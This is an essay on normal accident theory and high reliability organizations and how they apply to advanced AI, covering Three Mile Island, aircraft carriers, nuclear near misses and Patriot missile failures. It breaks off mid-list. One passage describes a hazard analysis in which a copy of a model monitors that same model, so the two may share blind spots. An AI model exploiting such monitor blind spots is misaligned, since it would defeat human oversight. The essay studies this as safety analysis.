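# Normal accident theory and high reliability organizations applied to advanced AI

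## What makes an accident "normal"?

Normal accident theory is a sociological theory of why some technologies have serious accidents that nobody foresaw. It began with Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999). High reliability research, which began at Berkeley in the 1980s, studies organizations that run hazardous technology at high capacity with very few serious accidents. Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are prone to normal accidents. Another claim is that AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models) could become high reliability organizations. Both claims depend on what Perrow meant by "normal", which he worked out from an accident at a nuclear power plant.

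### The accident at Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partly melted on March 28, 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, calls this the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, but says the small amount of radiation that escaped had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

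In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure flows over the core and picks up heat. In the steam generators, the heat passes to a second loop of water, which boils into steam that drives a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with a cushion of steam above it, regulates the pressure in the first loop. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high.

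At about 4 a.m. the pumps that feed the second loop stopped, probably because a little water had leaked into the air lines controlling some valves. This fault had occurred at the plant at least twice before. The turbine shut down, pressure in the first loop rose, the relief valve opened, and after eight seconds the reactor shut down automatically. All of this followed the design, but the fuel still gave off heat from radioactive decay, about 6 percent of what it produced at power, and that heat had to be removed. Emergency pumps started to feed the steam generators, but two valves on their lines were closed, most likely since a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag hung over one of the two lights that would have alerted the crew. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes.

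Meanwhile the relief valve, which should have closed after thirteen seconds, had stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and twenty-two minutes. The control room had a light for this valve, but as Perrow explained in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), it showed only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators saw that the command to close had been sent and assumed the valve had closed. A high temperature in the drain pipe below it might have alerted them to the mistake, but the valve had leaked for weeks and the pipe usually ran hot.

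Two minutes into the accident, with pressure falling, two large emergency pumps began to force about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the first loop. No instrument measured the water level over the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill up completely, or "go solid", because without the steam cushion the pressure becomes hard to control and equipment can break. So they shut one pump off and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute. Soon the water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer, so the level there stayed high while the core was losing coolant.

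About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and the computer printout at one point ran an hour and a half behind events. When the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water, the crew again followed their training and switched them off. The water level fell below the top of the core. Someone finally shut a backup valve at 6:22 a.m. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) credits the insight of someone who had just arrived with saving the rest.

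A presidential commission named the operators' actions as the major cause, but consultants to the NRC attributed the human errors to poor equipment design, displays, procedures and training. Perrow sided with the operators, arguing that most operator errors in such accidents count as errors only once someone has worked out what was happening. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, had shared the operators' fear of going solid. After the accident, the company told plants to keep the emergency pumps running. This proved dangerous when another plant did so some months later, and the rule was changed back to something close to the old one.

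### Complexity and coupling

Perrow counts four faults, three of which had happened before, and thinks the crew would have easily handled any one of them alone. The harm came from the way the faults combined, which the crew could not see. A slow leak had made the drain-pipe temperature useless as evidence of a stuck valve, and boiling in the core showed up as a high reading in a different tank.

Perrow calls this property *interactive complexity*, the degree to which a system's parts can affect each other in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. Linear interactions, by contrast, belong to the expected sequence of production or are at least in plain view. *Normal Accidents* gives the example of a crane operator who sees the hook fail above a boiler. Nobody planned for the load to hit the boiler, but the operator can see what will happen next. The explosion on the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*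 came from a complex interaction between an oil tank and the engines, which were connected only by being close together. The ship grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where the tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, leaked around a shaft into the hot engine room, evaporated and exploded.

Proximity is one source of complexity. Others are feedback loops, instruments that measure a quantity indirectly, processes that nobody fully understands, and parts that serve several others at once. Shared parts can lead to common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables several parts together, including parts meant to back each other up. Safety equipment can also cause failures. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature at the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core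 melted (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, 2011).

Complexity is a matter of degree. Most interactions in every system are linear, but Dick Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), a commentary on Perrow for a university course, suggests that in accident-prone systems the share is perhaps 90 percent instead of 99 percent. Complexity does not require advanced technology, since Perrow counts universities as complex.

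*Tight coupling* is the absence of slack between parts, so that a change in one affects another before anyone can step in. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, whereas crews at reactors from other builders would have had fifteen or thirty. Perrow says that in a tightly coupled system, processes cannot be delayed, steps must come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers therefore have to build in buffers and substitutes beforehand, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them. For example, a university that loses a teacher can find another, and students can take many of their courses in a different order.

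The two dimensions are separate, and Perrow crossed them in a two-by-two chart. These are some of the systems he placed on it:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Rail transport, dams, power grids | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, mining, research and development firms |

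Normal accidents belong to the top right cell of the chart, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled, and the flood may be unstoppable when it fails, but engineers can understand the failure, so the cause is a bad component rather than the character of the system. A university has odd interactions all the time, but it is loosely coupled, so there is usually time to recover from them. Systems can also move across the chart. Perrow notes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow flight lanes were technically feasible.

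### The test for a normal accident

In a *normal accident*, which Perrow also calls a system accident, several failures interact in a way that neither the system's designers nor its operators anticipated. In a *component failure accident*, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an anticipated sequence. Both kinds start with the failure of a part, and the amount of damage does not affect the classification. A serious accident in a complex, tightly coupled plant can therefore be a component failure accident.

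Few accidents qualify as normal. American nuclear plants were filing about 3,000 event reports a year when Perrow wrote. According to Piccard, Perrow estimated that a tenth of these events were accidents, meaning damage that reached a whole subsystem or more, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year.

Most of the famous disasters do not qualify either. In a 2001 article, Perrow concluded that the chemical leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, all of which he had reviewed in his afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, were not truly system accidents. Designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes, and all four accidents were "clearly avoidable". In the case of *Challenger*, managers overrode engineers who opposed the launch, which Perrow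 describes as an exercise of organizational power. A 2000 review of the book in MIT Technology Review had nevertheless said that the four accidents bore out his warnings perfectly.

Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, later added BP's Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Fukushima meltdowns to the list of accidents he attributed to management failure. He included Fukushima because the utility had admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He wrote that complexity and coupling had aided these accidents but not caused them. This was not entirely consistent with Perrow (2011), where he had cited Fukushima as an example of the cascading disasters that "normal" accidents produce.

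By 2012 Perrow was describing a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, but failures still combine to bring the system down. Three Mile Island may not fit this description. The 2001 article concedes that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, though Perrow argued there that an accident would have come eventually even if they had.

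The interaction had also been partly foreseen. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio faced the same kind of stuck valve and the same rising water level in the pressurizer, and they too cut back the emergency pumps. The plant was running at about 9 percent of capacity, and they found the valve in time. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox who investigated wrote a memo asking the company to warn other plants. The memo circulated within the company, which sent it out only after Three Mile Island, nineteen months after he wrote it. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had separately written up much the same sequence.

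Perrow's answer was that such warnings stand out only after an accident. The NRC then received some 2,000 event reports a year and had no reasonable system for analyzing them, and a warning helps a crew only if they know which kind of accident they are in. His answer seems right about the operators but is less convincing about the manufacturer, whose engineers had described the interaction in writing. The strictness of the test depends on whose anticipation counts. If one memo anywhere in an industry disqualifies an accident, very few accidents will count as normal.

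### Central control or local discretion

Perrow argued that tight coupling and complexity make opposite demands on an organization. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads too fast for discussion, so someone with a view of the whole system has to decide the responses in advance, and operators have to carry them out immediately. In a complex system, nobody at the top can predict what will go wrong, so the people closest to the fault need the freedom to diagnose it themselves and, if necessary, disregard the manual.

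A nuclear plant needs central control and local discretion at the same time, whereas a railway can manage with just the first and a university with just the second. At Three Mile Island, the crew promptly followed a standing rule about the pressurizer in a situation that the rule did not fit. A crew allowed to set such rules aside might have saved the core that day, but might also have damaged the plant on a day when the rule was right. Perrow recognized that both arrangements were needed but wrote that "we could not find a way to have both". He reported in 2001 that risky systems tended in practice to err toward centralization because designers and managers prefer it, and he saw no clear remedy short of a massive redesign that would reduce efficiency. High reliability researchers disagree, pointing to organizations that seem to combine central control and local discretion.

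### Abandon, restrict or improve

If better training and more safety devices cannot remove normal accidents, society can only choose which systems to have. Perrow sorted technologies by their potential for catastrophe and the cost of the alternatives. According to Piccard, Perrow thought society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, where the potential for catastrophe is high and he judged the alternatives cheap. He thought it should restrict some marine transport and some DNA research, and tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic.

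So Perrow would not abandon a system just because it is in the top right cell. He would keep chemical plants, which are in that cell. He also considered who would suffer in an accident. Operators and passengers accept some of the risk, while bystanders and future generations do not, and he thought nuclear accidents posed the greatest threat to future generations.

For systems worth keeping, Perrow recommended changes that move them out of the dangerous cell or reduce the possible damage: smaller operations, sites away from cities, owners who pay the full cost of accidents, and looser coupling. For example, he saw no engineering need to put pools of spent fuel on top of reactors. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* called his treatment of the economics vague and superficial. Perrow granted that giving up nuclear power would cause "serious" dislocation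 and said only that this might be better than contaminating a populated area. Dulac and colleagues think he is too pessimistic about engineering because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers.

### What "inevitable" means

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow calls normal accidents inevitable. He uses the term to describe a characteristic of the system and says it is "not a statement of frequency". He gives the example of death, which is normal even though each person dies only once.

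Suppose a system has a 0.1 percent chance of an accident in any year. Over ten years, its chance of at least one accident is about 1 percent (1 − 0.999^10). A hundred such systems, independent of each other, accumulate a thousand system-years over the same period, so the chance of at least one accident among them is about 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1,000).

If the yearly chance is a hundred times smaller, the hundred systems together have only about a 1 percent chance of an accident in the decade. An accident is "inevitable" in both cases, in the sense that any chance above zero approaches certainty if the systems run for long enough, but the two cases are very different for deciding whether to build them. The simple multiplication also works only if the systems fail independently. If all hundred share a hidden flaw, one cause may lead to accidents in many of them at once.

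In normal accident theory, complexity and coupling may indicate which of two systems is more exposed to accidents, but the theory has no formula for converting them into a yearly probability. Perrow based his 1981 forecast on a count of past events. There had been at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power, and he expected about 16 more in the next five years, over about 400 plant-years of operation. That is one serious accident or near accident per 25 plant-years.

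An accident also needs other conditions to become a catastrophe. Perrow reports that after Bhopal the US government counted seventeen releases in twenty years with the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions for a disaster, such as the wind direction and an unwarned population nearby, did not coincide in any of them. He later recalled that in 1984 he had expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. Chernobyl exploded in 1986, but he says it was not a normal accident.

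## How do some hazardous organizations avoid accidents, and does that refute Perrow?

On Perrow's account, an organization that runs complex, tightly coupled technology will eventually have a serious accident. In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that a few such organizations were doing much better than expected. La Porte was a political scientist, Rochlin had started out in physics, and Roberts studied organizational behavior. Most research on hazardous technology at the time started from accidents, but the Berkeley group decided to watch organizations on ordinary days.

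### The Berkeley fieldwork

The group began with the US air traffic control system, the electricity operations of Pacific Gas and Electric in California, and two Navy aircraft carriers, the USS *Enterprise* and the USS *Carl Vinson*. They later added the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Bourrier (2011) explains in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that they chose these cases because each already seemed to meet very high standards. They never drew a large sample to find out which organizations were reliable.

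Three senior researchers studied the carriers by going to sea for five to ten days at a time over three years. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third sat in the tower, according to Roberts, quoted in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011). Formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use at first because, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, they require researchers to know the basics of what is going on already.

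The carriers were the most extreme case. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe a young crew that turns over almost completely every forty months, on a ship where no one knows every task. The researchers expected this turnover to be dangerous but came to think it helped, because the ship had to keep training people and newcomers kept questioning how things were done.

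To land, a plane hooks a cable stretched across the carrier's deck, and the crew sets four braking engines for the plane's weight and speed. Setting an engine for too heavy a plane can pull the hook off, and setting it for too light a plane can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen in while two stations repeat the settings. By April 1987, planes had made 250,000 such landings on the *Enterprise*, requiring about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members estimated that six or seven serious errors had occurred in the whole US fleet in twenty years, which the researchers put at about one in a million settings.

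An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but events on the flight deck can move too fast for orders to pass up and down it. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the deck therefore has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations if they see a problem. Superiors may criticize the decision later, but they do not punish the sailor for a wrong call, and they often publicly congratulate the sailor for a right one.

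This looks like the combination of central control and local discretion that Perrow could not find. However, Dulac and colleagues point out that the sailor can only decide to call off the landing. That is nearly always safe at sea, where there is little other traffic. It is less safe at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to planes taking off on a crossing runway (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). The operators at Three Mile Island had no obviously safe choice, because running the emergency pumps and cutting them back were both risky.

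### Five habits

Karl Weick, an organizational theorist who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, condensed the findings into five attributes in a 1999 paper with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, which applies them to AI, describes practices that go with each:

- Preoccupation with failure: staff report all mistakes, study near misses (events that could have become accidents but did not), and treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
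- Reluctance to simplify: managers bring in people with different backgrounds and hold frequent adversarial reviews, so that an odd event gets more than one explanation.
- Sensitivity to operations: a small group keeps track of the whole system at all times and checks whether its behavior follows from known inputs.
- Commitment to resilience: teams rehearse surprises and practice improvising with the procedures they already have.
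- Deference to expertise: people with the relevant knowledge make the decision, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

The 1999 paper called the last attribute, deference to expertise, "under-specification of structures". Roberts says decisions follow rank in routine operations and move to the experts in emergencies or when the pace is high, so this deference does not replace the hierarchy.

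At Three Mile Island, these habits might have led someone to repair the leaking relief valve weeks earlier, so that a hot drain pipe would have signaled a new problem. But these habits are hard to keep up. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of the five attributes from Finland's transport agency, describes people who assume that each day will be a bad day, but concedes that this is not easy to sustain.

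Even a good culture can fail quickly. The submarine USS *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing boat in 2001, in part because a sonar operator and a technician did not question their commanding officer, although their job descriptions required them to. An article in APSF (2003), an anesthesia safety newsletter, said that the ship had gone from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours".

### The conditions around the habits

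The Berkeley researchers also reported conditions that an organization cannot just decide to adopt, such as well-understood technology. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", and that the technical processes were relatively stable. Leveson and colleagues reply that with knowledge this complete, standard safety engineering can lower the risk fairly easily. Perrow was worried about systems for which such knowledge is incomplete.

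Another condition was agreement on goals. La Porte and Consolini found that leaders prioritized both performance and safety, and that staff agreed. This is easier when the two rarely conflict. A carrier in peacetime can delay flights in bad weather without major consequences, but a company with a product deadline or a navy at war often cannot wait. The only organization Leveson and colleagues found that clearly put safety first in everything it did was SUBSAFE, a US Navy program that keeps submarine hulls watertight. No submarine had been lost to a hull failure in the program's 45 years. But flooding also ends a submarine's mission, so the program faces few trade-offs between safety and performance.

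The organizations also needed ample resources, above all time to train. The Navy once cut two weeks from a carrier's preparation to save money, and the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise. Rochlin and colleagues thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. The *Enterprise*, one of the two ships they studied, ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego. They suspected that combining two usually separate exercises had contributed.

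Finally, outsiders watched these organizations closely. Rochlin's criteria for a high reliability organization, which Roberts reprints, include that society lets it operate only if it stays reliable, and that people notice and criticize any lapse almost immediately. Bourrier considers this outside demand central to the original definition, and says that applying the label to any risky organization, as is now common, corrupts that definition.

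Because the group studied organizations that had both the habits and the conditions, the fieldwork cannot show how much the habits would achieve alone.

### Sagan's nuclear near misses

The two lines of research became open rivals with *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who tested both on the US nuclear arsenal. The arsenal looked like a good case for the Berkeley side because the military had money, discipline and constant training, and there had been no accidental nuclear war or detonation. Sagan nevertheless found a long series of near misses and concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better.

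During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

In another case, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could tell a real attack on the radar from a communications failure. In January 1968, one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the ice several miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, or if a bomb had gone off, the accident could have looked like an attack, and a safeguard against false warnings would have caused one.

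Sagan added to Perrow's account conflicting interests and obstacles to learning. Leaders may want safety above all, but the units below them also care about readiness, budgets and their own reputations. People who report a mistake risk blame, and secrecy keeps lessons inside one unit, so an organization may learn little from its near misses.

Leveson and colleagues object that the same near misses can be evidence either that the military was lucky or that the system was well defended. One way to decide between these readings is to ask what kept each event from becoming worse. At Thule, the design of the bombs helped prevent a nuclear explosion, which supports the second reading, but only luck kept the burning plane away from the radar.

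La Porte and Rochlin replied in 1994 that the two theories answer different questions. Perrow had asked why some systems eventually fail whatever their staff do, whereas they had asked how some organizations fail so rarely, and they had not claimed that accidents were impossible. La Porte regarded their work as a follow-up to Perrow's. Perrow disagreed, and he accused the Berkeley researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. (La Porte had once been a Marine Corps attack pilot.)

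Their reply seems fair as a description of the research. But the conflict still matters to someone deciding whether to build a hazardous system, who needs to know how far good organization can reduce the risk. Perrow was much more pessimistic about that than they were.

### When backups fail together

The clearest technical disagreement is over redundancy, or backups that take over or catch an error when something fails. The Berkeley group thought high reliability organizations needed it. Perrow and Sagan thought it adds complexity, encourages people to take risks, and gives little protection against common-mode failures.

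Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 demands. If they are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01). But if a shared cause, such as a maintenance error, also disables both once in 1,000 demands, the chance that both fail is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011. That is about once in 900 demands, eleven times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

The pair still fails only about a tenth as often as one safeguard, so the backup is worth having. But adding a third safeguard exposed to the same shared cause would only reduce failures from one in about 900 demands to one in about 1,000, while halving the rate of shared-cause failures would reduce them to one in about 1,700. Adding more safeguards that share a weakness is therefore usually a poor use of money.

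Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three new oil plugs. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organizations often get a false sense of control by multiplying low failure rates for single parts and then ignoring the risk.

The Navy seems to have understood this problem. Separate teams in separate compartments set a carrier's braking engines by hand, so an error shared by all the teams can come only from the tower, which has other independent checks. Leveson and colleagues conclude that redundancy protects against random failures in loosely coupled systems but not against design mistakes. They recommend cheaper methods, such as replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one.

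### Criticisms of normal accident theory

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins re-examined Three Mile Island in a 2001 article and concluded that it was not a normal accident. He blamed management failures, especially failures to pass on information, which he thought also explained many other disasters. His account fits the reactor manufacturer's failure to send out the memo after the similar event at Davis-Besse. Kroll and colleagues also include Three Mile Island among disasters whose hazards were well known beforehand. Hopkins later criticized high reliability theory too, in a 2013 paper mentioned in Surfing Complexity's *Normal incidents* (2023), so he was not defending the Berkeley side.

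Hopkins's criticism is serious because Perrow had already excluded most of the other famous disasters, so without Three Mile Island the theory loses its main example. The theory may still describe many of the smaller accidents Perrow counted in nuclear plants, and his point about hindsight still has some merit.

Complexity and coupling are also hard to measure, because Perrow gave examples of each but no scale for either. In a footnote he admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were partly from how often they had accidents, and wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity". If an analyst calls a system loosely coupled because it has few accidents, no safe system can count against the theory. Leveson and colleagues recommend classifying particular designs by their engineering features, rather than giving a whole industry one place on Perrow's chart.

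Leveson and colleagues also argue that Perrow's chart gets accident rates wrong. Commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons have good records despite being in the dangerous cell, while mining, which is outside it, has a bad one. This objection is only partly fair, because Perrow's theory concerns accidents from unexpected interactions, and miners can die in large numbers from familiar causes. They also cite chemical plants as dangerous factories that Perrow classed as safer systems, but his chart puts them in the dangerous cell. Still, a theory that doesn't predict overall accident rates needs some other test, and Perrow did not provide a precise one.

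### Criticisms of high reliability research

The Berkeley group picked organizations for their success and described what they did. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still selects cases this way. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether unsuccessful organizations have the same habits. Bourrier's fieldwork at four nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon, showed that comparison is possible. Workers often adjusted the rules informally at some plants but rarely at others, and she attributes the difference to how the plants were organized.

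The definition of high reliability was also loose. Roberts once proposed calling an organization highly reliable if, on tens of thousands of occasions, it could have failed catastrophically but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organization still in business would pass. One that had 50,000 chances of catastrophe in a year and suffered one would still have 49,999 successes. They want to compare accident rates across similar activities instead, and say the rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

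Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the Berkeley cases were tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep planes well apart and divide the sky into sectors, which gives them time to correct a mistake. Rochlin and colleagues themselves noted that controllers deliberately stay far from the edge. If so, the safety of air traffic control supports Perrow's advice to loosen coupling and doesn't show that good habits can make up for tight coupling.

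### Reliability and safety

Leveson and colleagues think both camps confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbors, and a plant that never runs is unreliable but safe.

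Their main example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its legs on the way down, the sensors produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed although every part, including the software, had worked as specified. Better parts or a second copy of the same software would not have helped.

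This is also a problem for Perrow's definition, because a normal accident requires several failures and here no component failed. Yet the designers had missed an interaction between parts, which is the kind of event his theory is about. Replacing "failures" with "events" in the definition would solve the problem, but the theory would then cover more accidents than he claimed. The problem is deeper for high reliability research, because staff who follow their procedures can still have an accident if the procedures are wrong, and staff who break a bad rule may prevent one.

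### What a good record can show

Diablo Canyon is probably the best counterexample to Perrow among the Berkeley cases, since he classed nuclear plants as both complex and tightly coupled, the combination he considered dangerous. But a few good years at one plant are weak evidence against him, because he would have expected them too. His 1981 forecast implied one serious accident or near accident per 25 plant-years, and at that rate a single reactor has about an 82 percent chance of going five years without one (0.96^5).

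The carrier evidence is much stronger because the crews repeat the same task so often. It shows that people who check each other constantly can make a familiar error very rare, even on a crowded deck with a young crew, but not that they can prevent accidents nobody has thought of. Even the familiar error did not disappear. A carrier makes 30,000 to 40,000 engine settings per deployment, so at one serious error per million settings, the fleet should expect one every 25 to 33 deployments.

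## Are AI systems prone to normal accidents?

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, predicted that AI would have accidents that nobody had foreseen and that practice does little to prevent. He was writing years before ChatGPT, about systems such as trading algorithms, image classifiers and autonomous weapons. He thought it plausible that many of them would be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

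### Maas's argument

Maas first discusses complexity. Many AI algorithms are "black boxes," meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. Developers cannot formally prove how such a system will behave or test it on every situation it will encounter. Opacity also makes it harder to learn from near misses, because operators may not know what one would look like.

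He then argues that many AI applications are tightly coupled. In financial markets, computer networks and war, AI systems react to each other so fast that a human supervisor may not be able to stop an error in time. Like Perrow and Sagan, he warns that extra safeguards can cause accidents, partly because people come to trust the machine too much.

The argument's other two premises concern people. The first is that the makers and operators of AI have aims besides safety. A team with a deadline may not report an anomaly that looks minor, and a company may keep quiet about a failure because the details could reveal how its system works. The second is that competition makes this worse, since rivals have to act faster and on poorer data, may attack each other's systems, and feel pressure to release products with little testing. These premises come more from Sagan's work on conflicting interests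 and obstacles to learning than from Perrow's. They are reasons to expect more AI accidents of every kind, including component failures, so they do not show that AI accidents will be normal accidents.

Maas allows two exceptions. First, some AI outputs take effect slowly because people have to carry them out, so a court that uses an algorithm in sentencing, for example, has time to look for errors. Second, in fields such as healthcare and transport, everyone wants the system to be safe, so even rivals may share what they learn. He thinks neither would apply on a battlefield.

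Maas advised regulators not to rely only on a "human in the loop", a person who approves what the system does, because that person may approve errors out of habit and then take the blame. He said regulators should look for ways to reduce coupling or opacity, and limit a system's speed and autonomy outside its intended setting. They should also encourage companies to share incident reports and to use a variety of AI designs, so that one flaw does not affect every system at once. He called these proposals "largely speculative".

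### Is an opaque model a complex system?

Perrow defines complexity by the interactions between parts, and an opaque model may have no other parts to affect. Suppose a model labels X-rays for a doctor and gets one wrong. Even if nobody can explain the error, people know what a wrong label can lead to. If the error harms a patient, the accident is a component failure accident.

Maas sometimes conflates opacity with complexity. He writes that AI systems suffer from common-mode failures because it can be unclear whether a fault lies in a sensor, the training data or an attack. That uncertainty makes a fault hard to diagnose, but it doesn't show that failures share a cause.

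*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) gives a better argument for the premise. Older translation software worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the result of each step before the next began. A modern system does the whole job in one neural network, without these checkpoints. This opacity removes chances to notice a fault early, much as the indirect instruments did at Three Mile Island.

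This matters most when the model is one part of a larger system, as it usually is in practice. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyzes an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer) doing research inside an AI company. It lists fourteen elements that affect the agent's safety, including a human auditor, an automatic code check, a team that can shut the agent down and two AI monitors. One monitor is a second copy of the model it watches, so the two may share blind spots, which would be a common-mode failure. Maas's first premise therefore seems right about many deployed systems, though not about a model alone.

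### How tightly coupled is AI?

Bianchi and colleagues placed the AI of their time on Perrow's chart as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems fed the output of one model into another. They expected future AI to move into the dangerous cell as companies connected models to each other and to things like cars. (Elsewhere in the same essay they write that AI systems already meet Perrow's criteria exactly, which contradicts their own chart.)

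Their idea of coupling also differs a little from Perrow's. They count parts as tightly coupled if they are connected and depend on each other, whereas Perrow looks at how much slack there is. In one of their examples, children ordered toys through Amazon's voice assistant without their parents' knowledge. The assistant was connected to a credit card, but parents can usually cancel an order or return the toys, so I would call this loose coupling in Perrow's sense. For a car that takes spoken commands, they propose a screen where the user confirms each operation. This safeguard works because it adds slack.

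Bianchi and colleagues add two dimensions to Perrow's chart. *Availability* means that almost anyone can get and run an AI model, unlike a reactor. *Incompleteness* means that AI systems are accurate only up to a certain level and often fail on unfamiliar inputs. Both raise the expected number of accidents, but neither makes an accident normal in Perrow's sense. Availability increases the number of systems in use, and incompleteness causes more of the small failures that might combine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that if many institutions use the same model, their failures may also happen together.

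Coupling depends on what a model controls, so the same model can be loosely coupled in one use and tightly coupled in another. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, therefore score each thing an AI system controls separately. They rate coupling and complexity, and also consider how soon an output takes effect, how well people can observe the system, how often anyone looks, and how easily an operator can correct a failure. The scores are rough, and Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the difference between linear and complex is "ultimately subjective". They estimate that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage, but a footnote describes one that got tangled in a sleeping person's hair, and paramedics had to help.

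Since 2023, companies have connected models to many more systems. The newsletter item *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* traces the change to OpenAI's support for plug-ins, which connect a model to other services. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company now trains and deploys teams of agents that communicate while working on the same task. Maas's exception for slow decisions applies in fewer and fewer cases as agents act without waiting for a person.

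In one scenario from *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), agents that trade electricity follow each other's behavior and make prices unstable, although no single agent has failed. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects agents that repair software outages to fix many problems, but eventually to meet one they cannot handle and make it worse. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still trying to fix it. This would be close to a textbook normal accident, but both examples are hypothetical.

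### The Patriot missile failures

Maas, following the defense analyst Paul Scharre, cites the Patriot air defense system as an example of normal accidents. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) mostly disagrees and traces the Patriot's failures to how the US Army and its contractor Raytheon developed the software. The system failed in two wars, and the failures had different causes.

In 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The software had a timing error that made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer long enough without a restart for the error to matter. The failure does not meet Perrow's definition of a normal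 accident, because a single known fault had the effect that the specialists would have predicted if they had known how crews used the computer.

The 2003 failures happened during the invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries endangered friendly aircraft three times:

- On March 23, a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The crew of the battery had about a minute to decide. Testers had already found that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile aimed at its radar, but nobody had corrected the problem or taught operators about it.
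- Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them.
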